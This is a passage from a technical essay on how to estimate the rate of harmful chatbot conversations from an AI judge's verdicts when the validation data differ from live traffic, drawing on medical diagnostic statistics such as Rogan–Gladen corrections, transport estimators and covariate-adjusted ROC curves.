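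Steingrimsson and colleagues call this the outcome-model estimator. A second version weights the validation items instead of predicting labels for the live ones. Each validation item gets a weight r(x), the odds that an item with features x comes from live traffic and not from the validation set:

Se = Σ_val r(x)·f·y / Σ_val r(x)·y

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, explain why these odds are the right weights. The odds are proportional to the frequency of x in the target population divided by its frequency in the source. The constant of proportionality depends on how many items the team happened to sample from each population, and it cancels when one weighted sum is divided by the other. The frequency ratio is difficult to estimate directly when x has many components, but there are many practical methods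 for predicting which of two datasets an item came from.

With only a few strata, each stratum's weight is its number of live items divided by its number of validation items. Suppose a month's traffic is one million conversations, and a team randomly draws and labels 2,000 live conversations from each stratum of the three-part chatbot example.

| Stratum | Live items | Harmful in sample | Harmful and flagged in sample | Weight |
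|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit requests | 50,000 | 400 | 380 | 25 |
| Fiction and role play | 150,000 | 80 | 48 | 75 |
| Everything else | 800,000 | 10 | 5 | 400 |

The judge catches 433 of the 490 harmful items in the unweighted sample, or 88%. Weighting changes this to 15,100 of 20,000, or 75.5%, which is the correct figure for this chatbot. The outcome-model estimator gives the same result here because it multiplies the sample's rates by the live counts, which is the same arithmetic in a different order. The drawback is that ten harmful items represent all the harm in 80% of the traffic, so if the judge had flagged six of them instead of five, the estimated sensitivity would have risen by two points.

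The denominator of 20,000 is an estimate of the number of harmful conversations, so dividing it by one million gives an estimated harm rate of 2.0%. This calculation uses the human labels and the traffic counts but none of the judge's verdicts. A team that believes the table is stable can therefore estimate its harm rate without a judge, and needs one only to act on individual conversations.

### Two working models and one assumption

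When the features are too numerous to tabulate, m(x) and r(x) both come from fitted models, and either model may be wrong. The third estimator combines them:

Se = [Σ_live f·m(x) + Σ_val r(x)·f·(y − m(x))] / [Σ_live m(x) + Σ_val r(x)·(y − m(x))]

In both the numerator and the denominator, the first sum is the outcome-model estimate. The second adds the model's errors on validation items, weighted so that those items resemble live traffic. If m(x) is right, the errors average out to zero for every x, even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are right, the second sum cancels whatever error m(x) makes on live items. The weights now have to add up to roughly the number of live items, because the constant in r(x) no longer multiplies everything. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true sensitivity if either model is right, a property that statisticians call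 double robustness.

They applied all three versions to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The model was tested on data from two American screening trials. The target population was everyone in the country who met the eligibility criteria of one of those trials, represented by 219 participants in a national health survey. The three estimates of sensitivity were all between 83% and 84%, compared with 61% in the pooled trial data. The estimates of specificity were about 41%, compared with 67% in the pooled data. The agreement among the three versions suggests that the choice of working model had little effect. All three rely on the transport assumption, so their agreement is not evidence for it. The analysis also had no lung-cancer outcomes for the survey participants to check the estimates against.

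Double robustness does not protect against a validation set whose harm rates within strata differ from those in deployment. If half the validation items in every stratum are harmful, the chatbot team can estimate m(x) perfectly, as 50% everywhere, and get every weight right. All three estimators will still put the harm rate at 50% and return the traffic-weighted sensitivity of 53.75%, because the transport assumption is false even though both working models are correct. Steingrimsson and colleagues offer an extension that lets the odds of the outcome differ between validation and deployment by a constant factor, but it requires guessing that factor or knowing the overall harm rate in deployment, which is unknown here.

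Within each stratum, the label and the verdict must have the same joint distribution in validation and deployment, so the first assumption in the table covers all four cells. Coarse strata make this assumption harder to satisfy. Prompt type, for example, doesn't determine the verdict, because the judge flags only some fiction. Even if 4% of fiction is harmful in both datasets, the harmful stories in validation may be cruder than the live ones. The judge will then catch a larger share of them in validation than in deployment, and the estimated sensitivity will be too high.

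A team could try to avoid this by using the full text of each conversation as x. A deterministic judge gives the same text the same verdict, and reviewers who follow one guideline should give it the same label wherever it came from, so the condition on labels is nearly guaranteed to hold. But m(x) would then be the probability of harm given the full text, and a model that estimated this accurately would be a better judge than the one under test. Strata make m(x) easy to estimate but require an assumption that is much less likely to be true.

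### What enrichment rules out

A team that deliberately adds harmful conversations to its validation set chooses that set's harm rate. It has no reason to expect the same rate in live traffic, so it cannot assume a stable table. In the fiction stratum, the logs are also inconsistent with a stable table, which would produce a live flag rate of 32.5%, while the judge's actual rate is 7.2%.

Enrichment rules out stable predictive values too, except by coincidence. The ratio Se_k/(1 − Sp_k) is 12 in the fiction stratum. With even odds of harm in the validation set, the odds of harm among flagged items are 12 to 1, which gives the 92.3% above. At a harm rate of 4%, the odds of harm are 1 to 24 overall and 1 to 2 among flagged items, so only a third of flags in deployment are correct. Wrongly assuming stable predictive values is harder to notice, because any flag rate is compatible with that assumption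 and the resulting estimate of 34% is a possible harm rate.

That leaves stable accuracy, which can survive enrichment as long as the added harmful items resemble those in live traffic.

All of this applies to a team that enriches by the true label or a close proxy, such as user complaints. Enriching by the judge's verdict instead preserves the predictive values but distorts sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the team labels 500 flagged and 500 unflagged fiction conversations, chosen at random from live traffic. About 167 of the flged ones and 9 of the unflagged ones will be harmful. Applying the predictive values from this sample to the flag rate of 7.2% gives the correct harm rate of 4%. But the judge appears to have flagged 167 of 176 harmful items, a sensitivity of 95% instead of 60%, and its apparent specificity falls from 95% to 60%. With those figures, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives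 a harm rate of about −61%.

Wu and Resnick recommend using classifier scores in this way to choose which items to label, because it can make better use of a limited number of labels. Their recommendation applies to the dataset the labelled items come from. Applying the result to later data requires assuming that either accuracy or predictive values stay the same. To carry accuracy forward from such a sample, the team must first weight the labelled items back to their original proportions of flagged and unflagged. A validation set that mixes complaints, red-team attacks and judge-flagged traffic, with no record of each item's source, satisfies neither assumption.

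### Stable accuracy without strata

Lee and colleagues compare five estimators for LLM judges by what each requires to stay the same between validation and deployment. Their positive class is "correct", so their sensitivity is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts. For a judge that flags harm, this corresponds to specificity, so anyone using their figures for such a judge has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

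Their list includes the estimator behind prediction-powered inference, a framework that combines a few true labels with many predictions. The estimator takes the judge's flag rate on the new data and adds the average gap between label and verdict in the validation set. In the fiction stratum, the judge flags 7.2% of the new items, and the validation harm rate is 17.5 points above the validation flag rate, so the estimate is 24.7%. But the gap depends on the harm rate. When half the items are harmful, the harmful items the judge misses outnumber the benign ones it flags. At a harm rate of 4% the reverse is true, and the gap is −3.2 points. The method works as intended when the labelled items are a random sample of the traffic being measured, but not with an enriched set.

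Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's accuracy is the same in both datasets. In their simulation, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the datasets have different rates of correct responses. But the simulation holds the judge's accuracy fixed, so it can't show whether a real judge's accuracy would stay the same.

Their main analysis leaves out features such as response length, which adds a requirement. Suppose the judge catches harm less often in long responses than in short ones, but its sensitivity at each length is the same in both datasets. Its overall sensitivity is then the same in both only if long responses make up the same share of harmful items in each. Correcting within groups defined by such features, which they leave to an appendix, removes that requirement because accuracy then has to be stable only within each group.

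### Why accuracy might be stable at all

The argument for stable accuracy in medicine is causal. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) defines a shift in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the mechanism that turns causes into effects stays the same. A disease causes its symptoms, so if the disease becomes more common and nothing else changes, patients with it have the same symptoms as before. Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same, but predictive values change. In prognosis, the features contribute to the outcome, as age and cholesterol do to a later heart attack, so predictive values stay the same, but sensitivity and specificity change. If a third factor causes both the feature and the outcome, as smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, a change in that factor can change both kinds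 of measure.

Van Amsterdam checked the theory against a registry of cardiovascular prediction models and found that discrimination, the ability to separate cases from non-cases, varied more between studies for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models, so the comparison is unbalanced.

An AI judge fits the third pattern best, because the reviewer and the judge read the same text, which is therefore a common cause of the label and the verdict. Harm as defined by the reviewer's label resembles Wu and Resnick's example of whether readers find a product review helpful, which depends on the review's text. They contrast this with the buyer's opinion of the product, which exists before the review and is expressed in it. A user's harmful intention likewise comes before the text and shapes it, but the reviewer labels the text,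 whatever the user intended.

Wu and Resnick show why consistent labelling doesn't make predictive values stable. Two quite different texts can receive the same score. For example, a judge may flag both a request for bomb instructions and a novelist's poisoning scene, and reviewers may label each of them consistently. But if most flagged items in the validation set are bomb requests and most in live traffic are scenes from novels, a much smaller share of live flags will be correct.

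The judge's sensitivity in a stratum is its probability of flagging each harmful text, averaged over the harmful texts in that stratum. Using the same judge and prompt in validation and deployment keeps the probability for each text the same, but the mix of harmful texts within the stratum must also stay the same. For specificity, the mix of benign texts must stay the same.

### The argument from shared causes

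Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, go further and argue that none of these measures is an intrinsic property of a marker. Their example is APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In their simplified model, a person develops the disease if they have the variant or some alternative cause, such as the effects of smoking, together with the other causes that every case requires. In the first population, 25% carry the variant, 15% have an alternative cause and 30% have the required causes. In the second, the figures are 30%, 20% and 40%. As a result, 10.9% of the first population and 17.6% of the second develop the disease.

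| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of positives with the disease | Share of negatives without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 69.0% | 80.4% | 30.0% | 95.5% |
| Second population, true values | 68.2% | 78.2% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Second population, assuming stable predictive values | 74.1% | 76.1% | 30.0% | 95.5% |
| Second population, assuming stable accuracy | 69.0% | 80.4% | 42.9% | 92.4% |

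Neither assumption gives the true values, although stable accuracy comes closer. The last row uses the second population's known disease rate, but a team with a judge knows only the flag rate, which corresponds here to the 30% who carry the variant. From that 30%, the Rogan–Gladen formula would estimate a disease rate of 21%, and assuming stable predictive values would give 12%. The true rate is 17.6%.

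Which measure carries over depends on which causes of the disease differ between the populations. Both predictive values are stable if the populations differ only in how common the variant is. Sadatsafavi and colleagues consider that unrealistic for most diseases, because the one cause that doctors happen to measure would have to explain the entire difference in prevalence. Sensitivity is stable only if the frequency of alternative causes keeps a constant ratio to the odds of carrying the variant, and they found no simple condition under which specificity is stable. In simulations with 10,000 pairs of populations per scenario, no method was best in every scenario. Assuming stable accuracy lost less information than assuming stable predictive values when the causes tended to rise and fall together, a pattern they expect to be common.

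The gene variant is a cause of the disease, whereas a diagnostic test result is an effect of it, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues reverse the model for tests. In their reversed model, a result is positive if the disease or an alternative trigger is present and the conditions required for any positive result are met. The test's accuracy carries over if the alternative triggers and the required conditions are equally common in both populations.

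The reversed model can describe a judge that flags a fiction conversation when the text is plain enough for the judge to interpret and is either harmful or full of alarming vocabulary. If 60% of texts are plain and, independently, 8.3% of benign texts have alarming vocabulary, the sensitivity is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, as in the validation set. If live users write more indirectly, so that only 45% of texts are plain, sensitivity falls to 45% and the false-alarm rate to 3.75%. With a true harm rate of 4%, the judge then flags 5.4% of live fiction, and correcting that figure with the validation accuracies gives an estimated harm rate of 0.7%.

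Splitting fiction into plain and indirect texts would make the judge's accuracy stable in each part, and the correction would then work for the plain texts. But in this model the judge never flags an indirect text, harmful or not, so Se_k + Sp_k − 1 is zero for that stratum and only human labels can measure the harm in it.

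## What covariate-adjusted ROC curves add, and what they leave out

The corrections so far start from a judge's verdicts, but many judges first produce a score, such as a probability of harm or a rating from 1 to 10, and flag whatever scores above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes both sensitivity and specificity, so a scoring judge has a range of possible accuracies in each stratum. Medical statisticians describe this range with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which they can adjust for patients' characteristics, or covariates. The adjusted curve averages over strata, so it is easy to mistake for the reweighted accuracy that a harm-rate estimate needs.

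An ROC curve plots the judge's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp, at every threshold. In an invented example, a judge's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for benign items and on 1.5 for harmful items. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 44%. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises these to 16% and 69%. The curve passes through both points, and ROC(t) is the sensitivity at the threshold that produces a false-alarm rate of t.

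The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. This judge's AUC is 0.856, and a judge that scored items at random would have an AUC of 0.5. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, object to the AUC because a doctor's task is never to say which of two people is ill. They consider the sensitivity at a chosen false-alarm rate more meaningful.

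An ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank the items, so adding one point to every score leaves it unchanged. Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz (2020), in *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, count this as an advantage because it allows comparisons between tests measured in different units. The same property is a drawback for a team whose judge has a fixed threshold.

### Equal curves, unequal accuracy

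Suppose the scores above come from ordinary chat. In fiction, the judge rates every item one point higher, whether it is harmful or benign, because stories contain more alarming words.

| Stratum | Mean benign score | Mean harmful score | AUC | Sensitivity at a 5% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate at threshold 1.645 | Sensitivity at threshold 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0 | 1.5 | 0.856 | 44% | 5% | 44% |
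| Fiction | 1 | 2.5 | 0.856 | 44% | 26% | 80% |

The judge's ROC curves are identical in the two strata, so it separates harmful from benign items equally well in both. But at a single threshold of 1.645, its sensitivity (Se_k) and specificity (Sp_k) differ greatly between the strata. A team that compared only the AUCs might decide it didn't need to stratify, and apply the accuracies from ordinary chat to fiction. If 2% of fiction is harmful, the judge flags 27% of all fiction. With ordinary chat's sensitivity of 44% and specificity of 95%, the Rogan–Gladen formula then gives an estimated harm rate of 56%.

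Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, distinguish two effects that a covariate can have on a test. The first is to move the test's operating point along an ROC curve, as fiction does here. Differences in equipment between hospitals may also do this, by raising or lowering everyone's measurements without making the ill harder to tell from the well. The second is to change the curve itself. Reweighting has to account for both effects, but comparing ROC curves detects only the second.

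### The pooled curve depends on the case mix

The simplest ROC analysis ignores strata. It pools all the harmful items, pools all the benign items, and applies one threshold to everything. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, show that each point on this pooled curve averages the strata's false-alarm rates and sensitivities with the weights derived earlier. Each point therefore gives a false-alarm rate and a sensitivity that are correctly weighted for the case mix of the data at hand.

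The pooled curve is not an average of the strata's own curves, because one threshold gives a different false-alarm rate in each stratum. In the example, it can lie well above or well below the curve that both strata share:

| Harmful items that are fiction | Benign items that are fiction | Single threshold giving 5% false alarms overall | Sensitivity on the pooled curve | Sensitivity on each stratum's own curve |
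|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.34 | 38% | 44% |
| 80% | 20% | 2.00 | 61% | 44% |
| 20% | 80% | 2.55 | 21% | 44% |

When most of the harm is in fiction, the extra point the judge gives stories helps it rank harmful items above benign ones. Janes and Pepe describe the same problem with prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older, and older men tend to have higher PSA, so the pooled curve overstates how well PSA separates men with the cancer from men of the same age without it.

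Statisticians treat the difference from 44% as a bias because they want to know how well a test works among comparable people. A team estimating a harm rate instead needs the error rates of the deployed judge, with its single threshold, on the mix of cases in live traffic. The pooled figure of 61% is the right sensitivity for that team if live traffic has the case mix in the second row and the threshold is 2.00.

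### The covariate-adjusted curve

Janes and Pepe proposed the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, or AROC, to remove the covariate's own contribution:

AROC(t) = ∫ ROC_x(t) dH_D(x)

Here ROC_x, the covariate-specific curve, is the ROC curve for items with features x, and H_D is the distribution of those features among the positive (harmful) items. With a few strata, the integral becomes a sum of each stratum's sensitivity at false-alarm rate t, weighted by the stratum's share of all harmful items.

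The AROC at t is also the overall sensitivity of a judge whose threshold in each stratum is set to flag a fraction t of that stratum's benign items. In the example, thresholds of 1.645 for ordinary chat and 2.645 for fiction give a 5% false-alarm rate in both. The AROC at 5% is 44% for every case mix in the table above.

Estimating the curve takes three steps:

1. Model the benign scores in each stratum. With few strata, the observed scores can serve as the model. With many features, the team can fit a regression.
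2. For each harmful item, find the fraction of benign items in its own stratum that score at least as high. Statisticians call this the item's placement value.
3. Estimate AROC(t) as the share of harmful items whose placement value is t or less.

Whether a harmful case counts as detected depends on the benign cases it is compared with. Only 0.6% of benign chat scores 2.5 or higher, but 6.7% of benign fiction does. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmful story with a score of 2.5 therefore counts as missed, although a harmful chat with the same score would count as detected.

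Because step 2 compares each harmful item with benign items from its own stratum, the AROC doesn't depend on how many benign items the team draws from each stratum, as long as it draws them at random within the stratum. Those numbers do affect the precision of the estimate. Janes and Pepe's variance formula has one term for the limited number of harmful items and another for the error in setting thresholds from benign ones. In the example at t = 5%, if both groups have the same case mix, the terms are 0.25 divided by the number of harmful items and 0.70 divided by the number of benign items. If 80% of the harmful items but only 20% of the benign items are fiction, the 0.70 rises to 2.26. Janes and Pepe report that matching the two groups' case mix is optimal when a covariate shifts scores without changing discrimination.

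They applied the method to 429 American physicians who developed prostate cancer within 12 years of giving a blood sample, and to 1,287 age-matched physicians who did not. The curve for PSA hardly varied with age, so the AROC was a fair description of every age group. At an age-specific false-alarm rate of 5%, PSA identified 27% of the men who were later diagnosed (95% confidence interval 23% to 32%). An ordinary pooled curve would have been too low, because matching by age doesn't by itself adjust for age. The same thing happens in the first row of the table, where the two groups have the same case mix and the pooled sensitivity is 38% instead of 44%.

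### The same missing weights

H_D is the case mix of harmful items, so estimating the AROC in deployment requires the same unknown weights as estimating overall sensitivity there. If all strata share one ROC curve, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, an AROC from a validation set applies only to that set's mix of harmful items.

A deployed judge usually has one threshold for all traffic, so its operating point is generally not on the AROC. If half the harmful items and half the benign items are fiction, a threshold of 1.645 gives an overall false-alarm rate of 15.5% and a sensitivity of 62%. The AROC gives a sensitivity of 69% at that false-alarm rate, so a team that used the AROC figure would overstate the judge's sensitivity by about seven points.

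A team that stores the judge's scores could make the judge's accuracies match the AROC by using a different threshold in each stratum for counting, while leaving the live threshold alone. With thresholds of 1.645 and 2.645, the judge has a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 95% in both strata, so one Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right harm rate for any case mix. This depends on the strata having the same ROC curve. *ROCnReg* (Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio, 2020) points out that thresholds chosen this way fix the false-alarm rate in each stratum, but the sensitivity may still vary. If it does, the team has to correct each stratum separately, as before.

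One can also fix sensitivity and let specificity vary. Li, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Covariate adjustment in continuous biomarker assessment*, do this for aggressive prostate cancer, where missing a case usually does far more harm than a false alarm that a biopsy would correct. They set each group's threshold to reach a chosen sensitivity, such as 95%, and average the resulting specificities over the people without the disease.

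For a judge, the weights in this version are easy to estimate, because overall sensitivity is 95% for any mix of harmful items and traffic shares are close to the right weights for specificity. But the thresholds depend on the lowest-scoring harmful items. In a stratum with 20 harmful validation items, the threshold for 95% sensitivity lies just above the lowest score among those items, so one odd item can move it a long way. Coarse scores can be a problem for either method. If a judge is run four times on each item and its score is the number of flags, only five scores are possible, and the team may find no thresholds that give every stratum the same sensitivity or the same false-alarm rate.

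### When strata are thin

Four prompt types, five languages and three lengths make 60 strata, with 120 separate values of Se_k and Sp_k to estimate. A regression like Elie and Coste's can estimate them with far fewer coefficients by assuming that the features combine in a simple way. Their regression models a test's yes-or-no result, whereas a regression on scores uses more information from each item, because it distinguishes a harmful item just below the threshold from one far below it.

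Sewak and Hothorn (2022), in *Transformation models for ROC analysis*, provide a model of this kind. It finds a transformation h of the score that makes the distribution fit a standard shape, such as a bell curve, and then describes the average transformed score with three terms. For an item with feature x, and with y equal to 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if benign, the average is

δ·y + ξ·x + γ·x·y

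The first coefficient, δ, is the distance between harmful and benign scores when x is zero. The second, ξ, moves all scores up or down together, and the third, γ, changes that distance. In the fiction example, x is 1 for fiction and 0 for chat, δ is 1.5, ξ is 1 and γ is 0. For the 60 strata, if the effects of prompt type, language and length add up, the model needs 19 coefficients and the transformation h.

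The covariate-specific ROC curve depends on δ + γ·x and doesn't involve ξ at all. The accuracies at a fixed threshold c do. For bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1, and with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

Se_x = Φ(δ + ξ·x + γ·x − h(c))

Sp_x = Φ(h(c) − ξ·x)

For fiction, these give 80% and 74%. A report that gives only the curves, or only γ, omits a number needed to estimate the harm rate.

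Inácio and colleagues call this the induced approach because the curve is derived from models of the harmful and benign scores. The alternative is to model the curve directly. For each harmful item and each of several false-alarm rates, the analyst records whether the item's placement value falls below that rate, then fits a regression to those binary outcomes. The induced approach is better suited to a judge with a fixed threshold, since the fitted score distributions give the judge's accuracy on harmful items and on benign items at that threshold.

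Janes and colleagues note that, in the direct approach, the features used to model the benign scores may differ from those that affect the curve. A team can therefore include severity in the model of the curve alone and estimate how much sensitivity falls from blatant to mild harm at the same false-alarm rate. To combine the two sensitivities, the team still needs the ratio of mild to blatant harm, which is unknown.

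### Testing for a covariate effect

Fanjul-Hevia, Pardo-Fernández and González-Manteiga (2024), in *A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves*, propose a sequence of tests for deciding which curve to use. The analyst first tests whether the covariate-specific curves are all equal. If they are, the analyst then tests whether the AROC equals the pooled curve. Fanjul-Hevia and colleagues found no existing method for this second test, so they developed one. It estimates the two curves from separate parts of the data, measures the distance between them, and uses resampling to judge whether chance could explain a distance that large.

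Their order of testing fits the advice elsewhere in this literature, though a harm-rate estimate has different needs:

| What the features do to the scores | Curve that statisticians recommend | What a harm-rate estimate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pooled | One sensitivity and one specificity |
| Shift them, with equal discrimination | AROC, which equals every stratum's curve | Se_k and Sp_k at the threshold in use |
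| Change discrimination | Covariate-specific curves, with the AROC as a summary | Se_k and Sp_k at the threshold in use |

Janes and Pepe add that a feature that itself predicts disease may be more useful when combined with the test. For a judge, that would mean using both prompt type and score to estimate the probability that a conversation is harmful. This is sensible for deciding what to do about one conversation, but it creates a new judge whose accuracy the team would have to measure.

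A team could also go wrong by testing only whether the AROC differs from the pooled curve. Fanjul-Hevia and colleagues include a scenario in which a covariate changes the scores of the diseased but not of the healthy. The AROC and the pooled curve then coincide, although the covariate-specific curves range from nearly useless to nearly perfect. For a judge, suppose benign scores have mean 0 in two strata, while harmful scores have mean 1 in the first and 3 in the second. At a threshold of 1.645, sensitivity is 26% in the first stratum and 91% in the second. A validation set with equal numbers of harmful items from each gives an overall sensitivity of 59%. If four fifths of the harmful items in deployment come from the first stratum, the true figure is 39%, so the validation estimate is 20 points too high even though the two curves coincide.

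A test that compares the covariate-specific curves may miss a difference because there are too few cases. Janes and colleagues fitted a direct regression to data from a newborn hearing test on 5,056 ears, of which only 149 were impaired. In the fitted curves, sensitivity at a 20% false-alarm rate rises from about 24% at the lowest age plotted to 57% at the highest. But the effect of age was not statistically significant, because its 95% interval ran from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimate. A team with 149 harmful items could see the same result and merge strata that differ greatly. For reweighting, the intervals for Se_k and Sp_k at the threshold in use are more informative than a test of whether the curves are equal.

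### What has to stay the same

Any of these curves can be applied to live traffic only if the ROC curve for given features is the same there as in the validation set. This is a weaker requirement than stable accuracy, because it allows scores to drift. Suppose a new version of the chatbot writes in a style that raises the judge's score by one point on every item, harmful or benign. The curve stays the same, but at a threshold of 1.645 the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 26% and sensitivity rises from 44% to 80%.

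If only the scores have drifted, a team can find the new operating point without labelling any harmful live items. Most live items are benign, so a few hundred human labels give a reasonable estimate of the false-alarm rate in a large stratum. In this example, the validation curve gives a sensitivity of 80% at that rate. The estimate is less precise where the curve is steep. Around a false-alarm rate of 5%, each percentage point of error in that rate changes the estimated sensitivity by nearly four points.

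The method fails if the ROC curve within a stratum differs between validation and deployment. For example, if the harmful cases in a stratum are milder in deployment, their mean score might be 1 instead of 1.5. Sensitivity at a threshold of 1.645 would then fall from 44% to 26%, but the validation curve would still give 44%. Labeling benign traffic would not reveal the drop, because benign scores are unaffected and the false-alarm rate is still 5%.

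## What simulations show about bias and precision

In a simulation, the analyst sets the true harm rate and can measure how far each estimate is from it. Published simulations of the Rogan–Gladen correction show that it removes bias when the judge's accuracy is stable, but often makes the estimates much noisier. Only one of the simulations below changes the mix of cases among the positives, and its correction uses information that a team using an AI judge wouldn't have.

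### Changing the share of positives

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Half of the 1,000 test responses were correct. The share of correct responses in the 200-item validation set varied from 25% to 75%, and they averaged each estimator's error over 10,000 runs. As mentioned earlier, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. These settings imply the following average estimates of the true 50%:

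| Estimator | 25% of validation items correct | 75% of validation items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | 60% | 60% |
| Validation labels alone | 25% | 75% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 40% | 60% |
| Stable predictive values | 32% | 66% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | 50% |

Each simulated verdict is drawn at random with odds that depend only on the true label, so the result does little more than confirm the algebra. It would not survive a small change to the design. Suppose the correct responses come in two kinds, one that the judge always accepts and one that it accepts 80% of the time. With equal numbers of each in the validation set, measured sensitivity is still 90%. If the harder kind makes up four fifths of the correct responses in the test set, true sensitivity there is 84% and the Rogan–Gladen estimate averages 45%, however many runs or labels the simulation uses.

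Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, repeated the test with a real judge. They had GPT-4o-mini predict the human choice for 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. They varied the share of validation pairs in which the first response won, while that share stayed at about 51% in the test set. The mean absolute bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed below 0.7 percentage points. But their own method had a bias of −14 points when the validation share was 30% and +14 points when it was 70%. It learns the average human verdict for each judge score, so it assumes stable predictive values, and its estimate shifts toward the validation set's base rate.

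This is better evidence than coin flips because GPT-4o-mini's mistakes presumably depend on the pair. But changing how many first-response wins enter the validation set doesn't change what kind of wins they are, so the case mix within each class was the same in both sets, as in the simulation by Lee and colleagues.

When the two sets had the same base rate, the ranking reversed. The root-mean-square error, a typical distance between estimate and truth, was 3.2 points for Rogan–Gladen and 0.9 for Landesberg and Narayan's method. If both errors are mostly noise, Rogan–Gladen would need about twelve times as many labels to match that lower error. Landesberg and Narayan give two reasons for the difference. Rogan–Gladen divides by Se + Sp − 1, which was about 0.4 for this judge, so it more than doubles every error in the inputs. It also reduces the judge's score to a yes or a no.

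### Transporting a cancer test

In *Generalizing and Transporting Diagnostic Test Performance to a Target Population*, Zhong, Dai and colleagues changed the mix of positive cases among simulated patients. The work is a 2023 conference poster from GRAIL, which makes a blood test for many cancers at once, but the results don't describe that test. GRAIL funded the work, and all four authors were GRAIL employees who held stock in Illumina.

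The poster describes two populations of a million people each. Population B is older than population A, smokes more, and has twice the cancer rate (3% against 1.5%). In B, 80% of cancers are at stage 3 or 4, compared with 30% in A, and the test detects late cancers more easily. Zhong and colleagues hid B's test results and tried to estimate the test's accuracy in B from a study in A. They weighted the study's participants to resemble B in cancer status, stage, age, sex and smoking.

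Over 1,000 runs, the average error in sensitivity was about a tenth of a percentage point with data from a screening study of 5,000 people in A, and smaller with data from a case–control study of 250 patients and 250 healthy people. But the mean squared errors correspond to typical errors of about 10 points for the screening study and 7 points for the case–control study. The screening study did worse because so few of its participants had cancer (89 in the poster's example).

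The case–control study was instead less precise on specificity, with a typical error of 2.2 points compared with 0.5 for the screening study, because it had only 250 healthy people in whom to measure false alarms. Its specificity estimate was almost unbiased, but it overestimated the share of positive results that were correct by 4.6 points on average. This happened because underestimating a small false-alarm rate raises that share more than overestimating the rate by the same amount lowers it. A validation set with many harmful items and few benign ones has the same problem.

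Calculating the weights requires the true cancer status and stage of each person in the target population. For an AI judge, the equivalent is the human label and severity of every live conversation, and a team that had these would already know its harm rate.

The poster also reports two sensitivities for population B, a "marginally adjusted" 77.0% and an unadjusted 67.6%. The adjusted figure averages the sensitivity at each combination of age, sex and smoking over everybody in B, nearly all of whom are healthy, so it estimates the share of people who would test positive if the whole population had cancer. The unadjusted figure averages only over the people who have cancer, so it estimates the share of them that the test catches. The chatbot example used the same two kinds of average. Weighting by traffic share, like the adjusted figure, gave 53.75%, and weighting by the mix of harmful items,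 which is the correct choice for estimating a harm rate, gave 75.5%.

The choice affects how well the transport seems to work. In the run that the poster shows, the adjusted sensitivity carried over from A's screening study is 80.4%, which is 3.4 points above its target of 77.0%. The unadjusted sensitivity is 80.6%, which is 13 points above its target of 67.6%. The typical error is 10 points, so chance could explain that gap. Chance may also explain why B's adjusted figure is higher than its unadjusted one. By the poster's stated rule, sensitivity rises with age and smoking, and patients are older and more likely to smoke, so the average over patients should be higher. But that rule can't be exactly what produced the figures, because it caps specificity at 89% and the poster reports about 97%.

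### The noise in one large stratum

Lee and colleagues give a variance formula for the Rogan–Gladen estimate that also applies within a stratum. Let N_k be the number of live items in stratum k, and let n_0k and n_1k be the numbers of benign and harmful validation items there. Then

Var(π_k) ≈ [ q_k(1 − q_k)/N_k + (1 − π_k)²·Sp_k(1 − Sp_k)/n_0k + π_k²·Se_k(1 − Se_k)/n_1k ] / (Se_k + Sp_k − 1)²

If the team labels each stratum separately, the variance of the overall harm rate is Σ w_k²·Var(π_k).

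In the three-stratum chatbot example, "everything else" has 80% of the traffic, a harm rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. If the team has 200 benign labels there, uncertainty in specificity alone gives π_k a standard error of 0.995 × √(0.99 × 0.01/200)/0.49, or 1.43 percentage points. Multiplied by the traffic share, that contributes about 1.1 points to the standard error of an overall harm rate of 2%. The other two terms hardly matter. The flag rate contributes 0.02 points with 800,000 live items, and sensitivity contributes 0.06 points with only 50 harmful labels.

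Reducing the contribution of specificity to 0.2 points takes about 6,500 benign labels. The reason is easy to see from the number of false flags that 200 benign labels are likely to contain:

| False flags among 200 benign items | Chance of this result | Estimated overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 27% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 18% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 9% | 0.3% |

Each additional false flag lowers the estimate by about 0.8 points, even though every other quantity in this calculation is exactly right.

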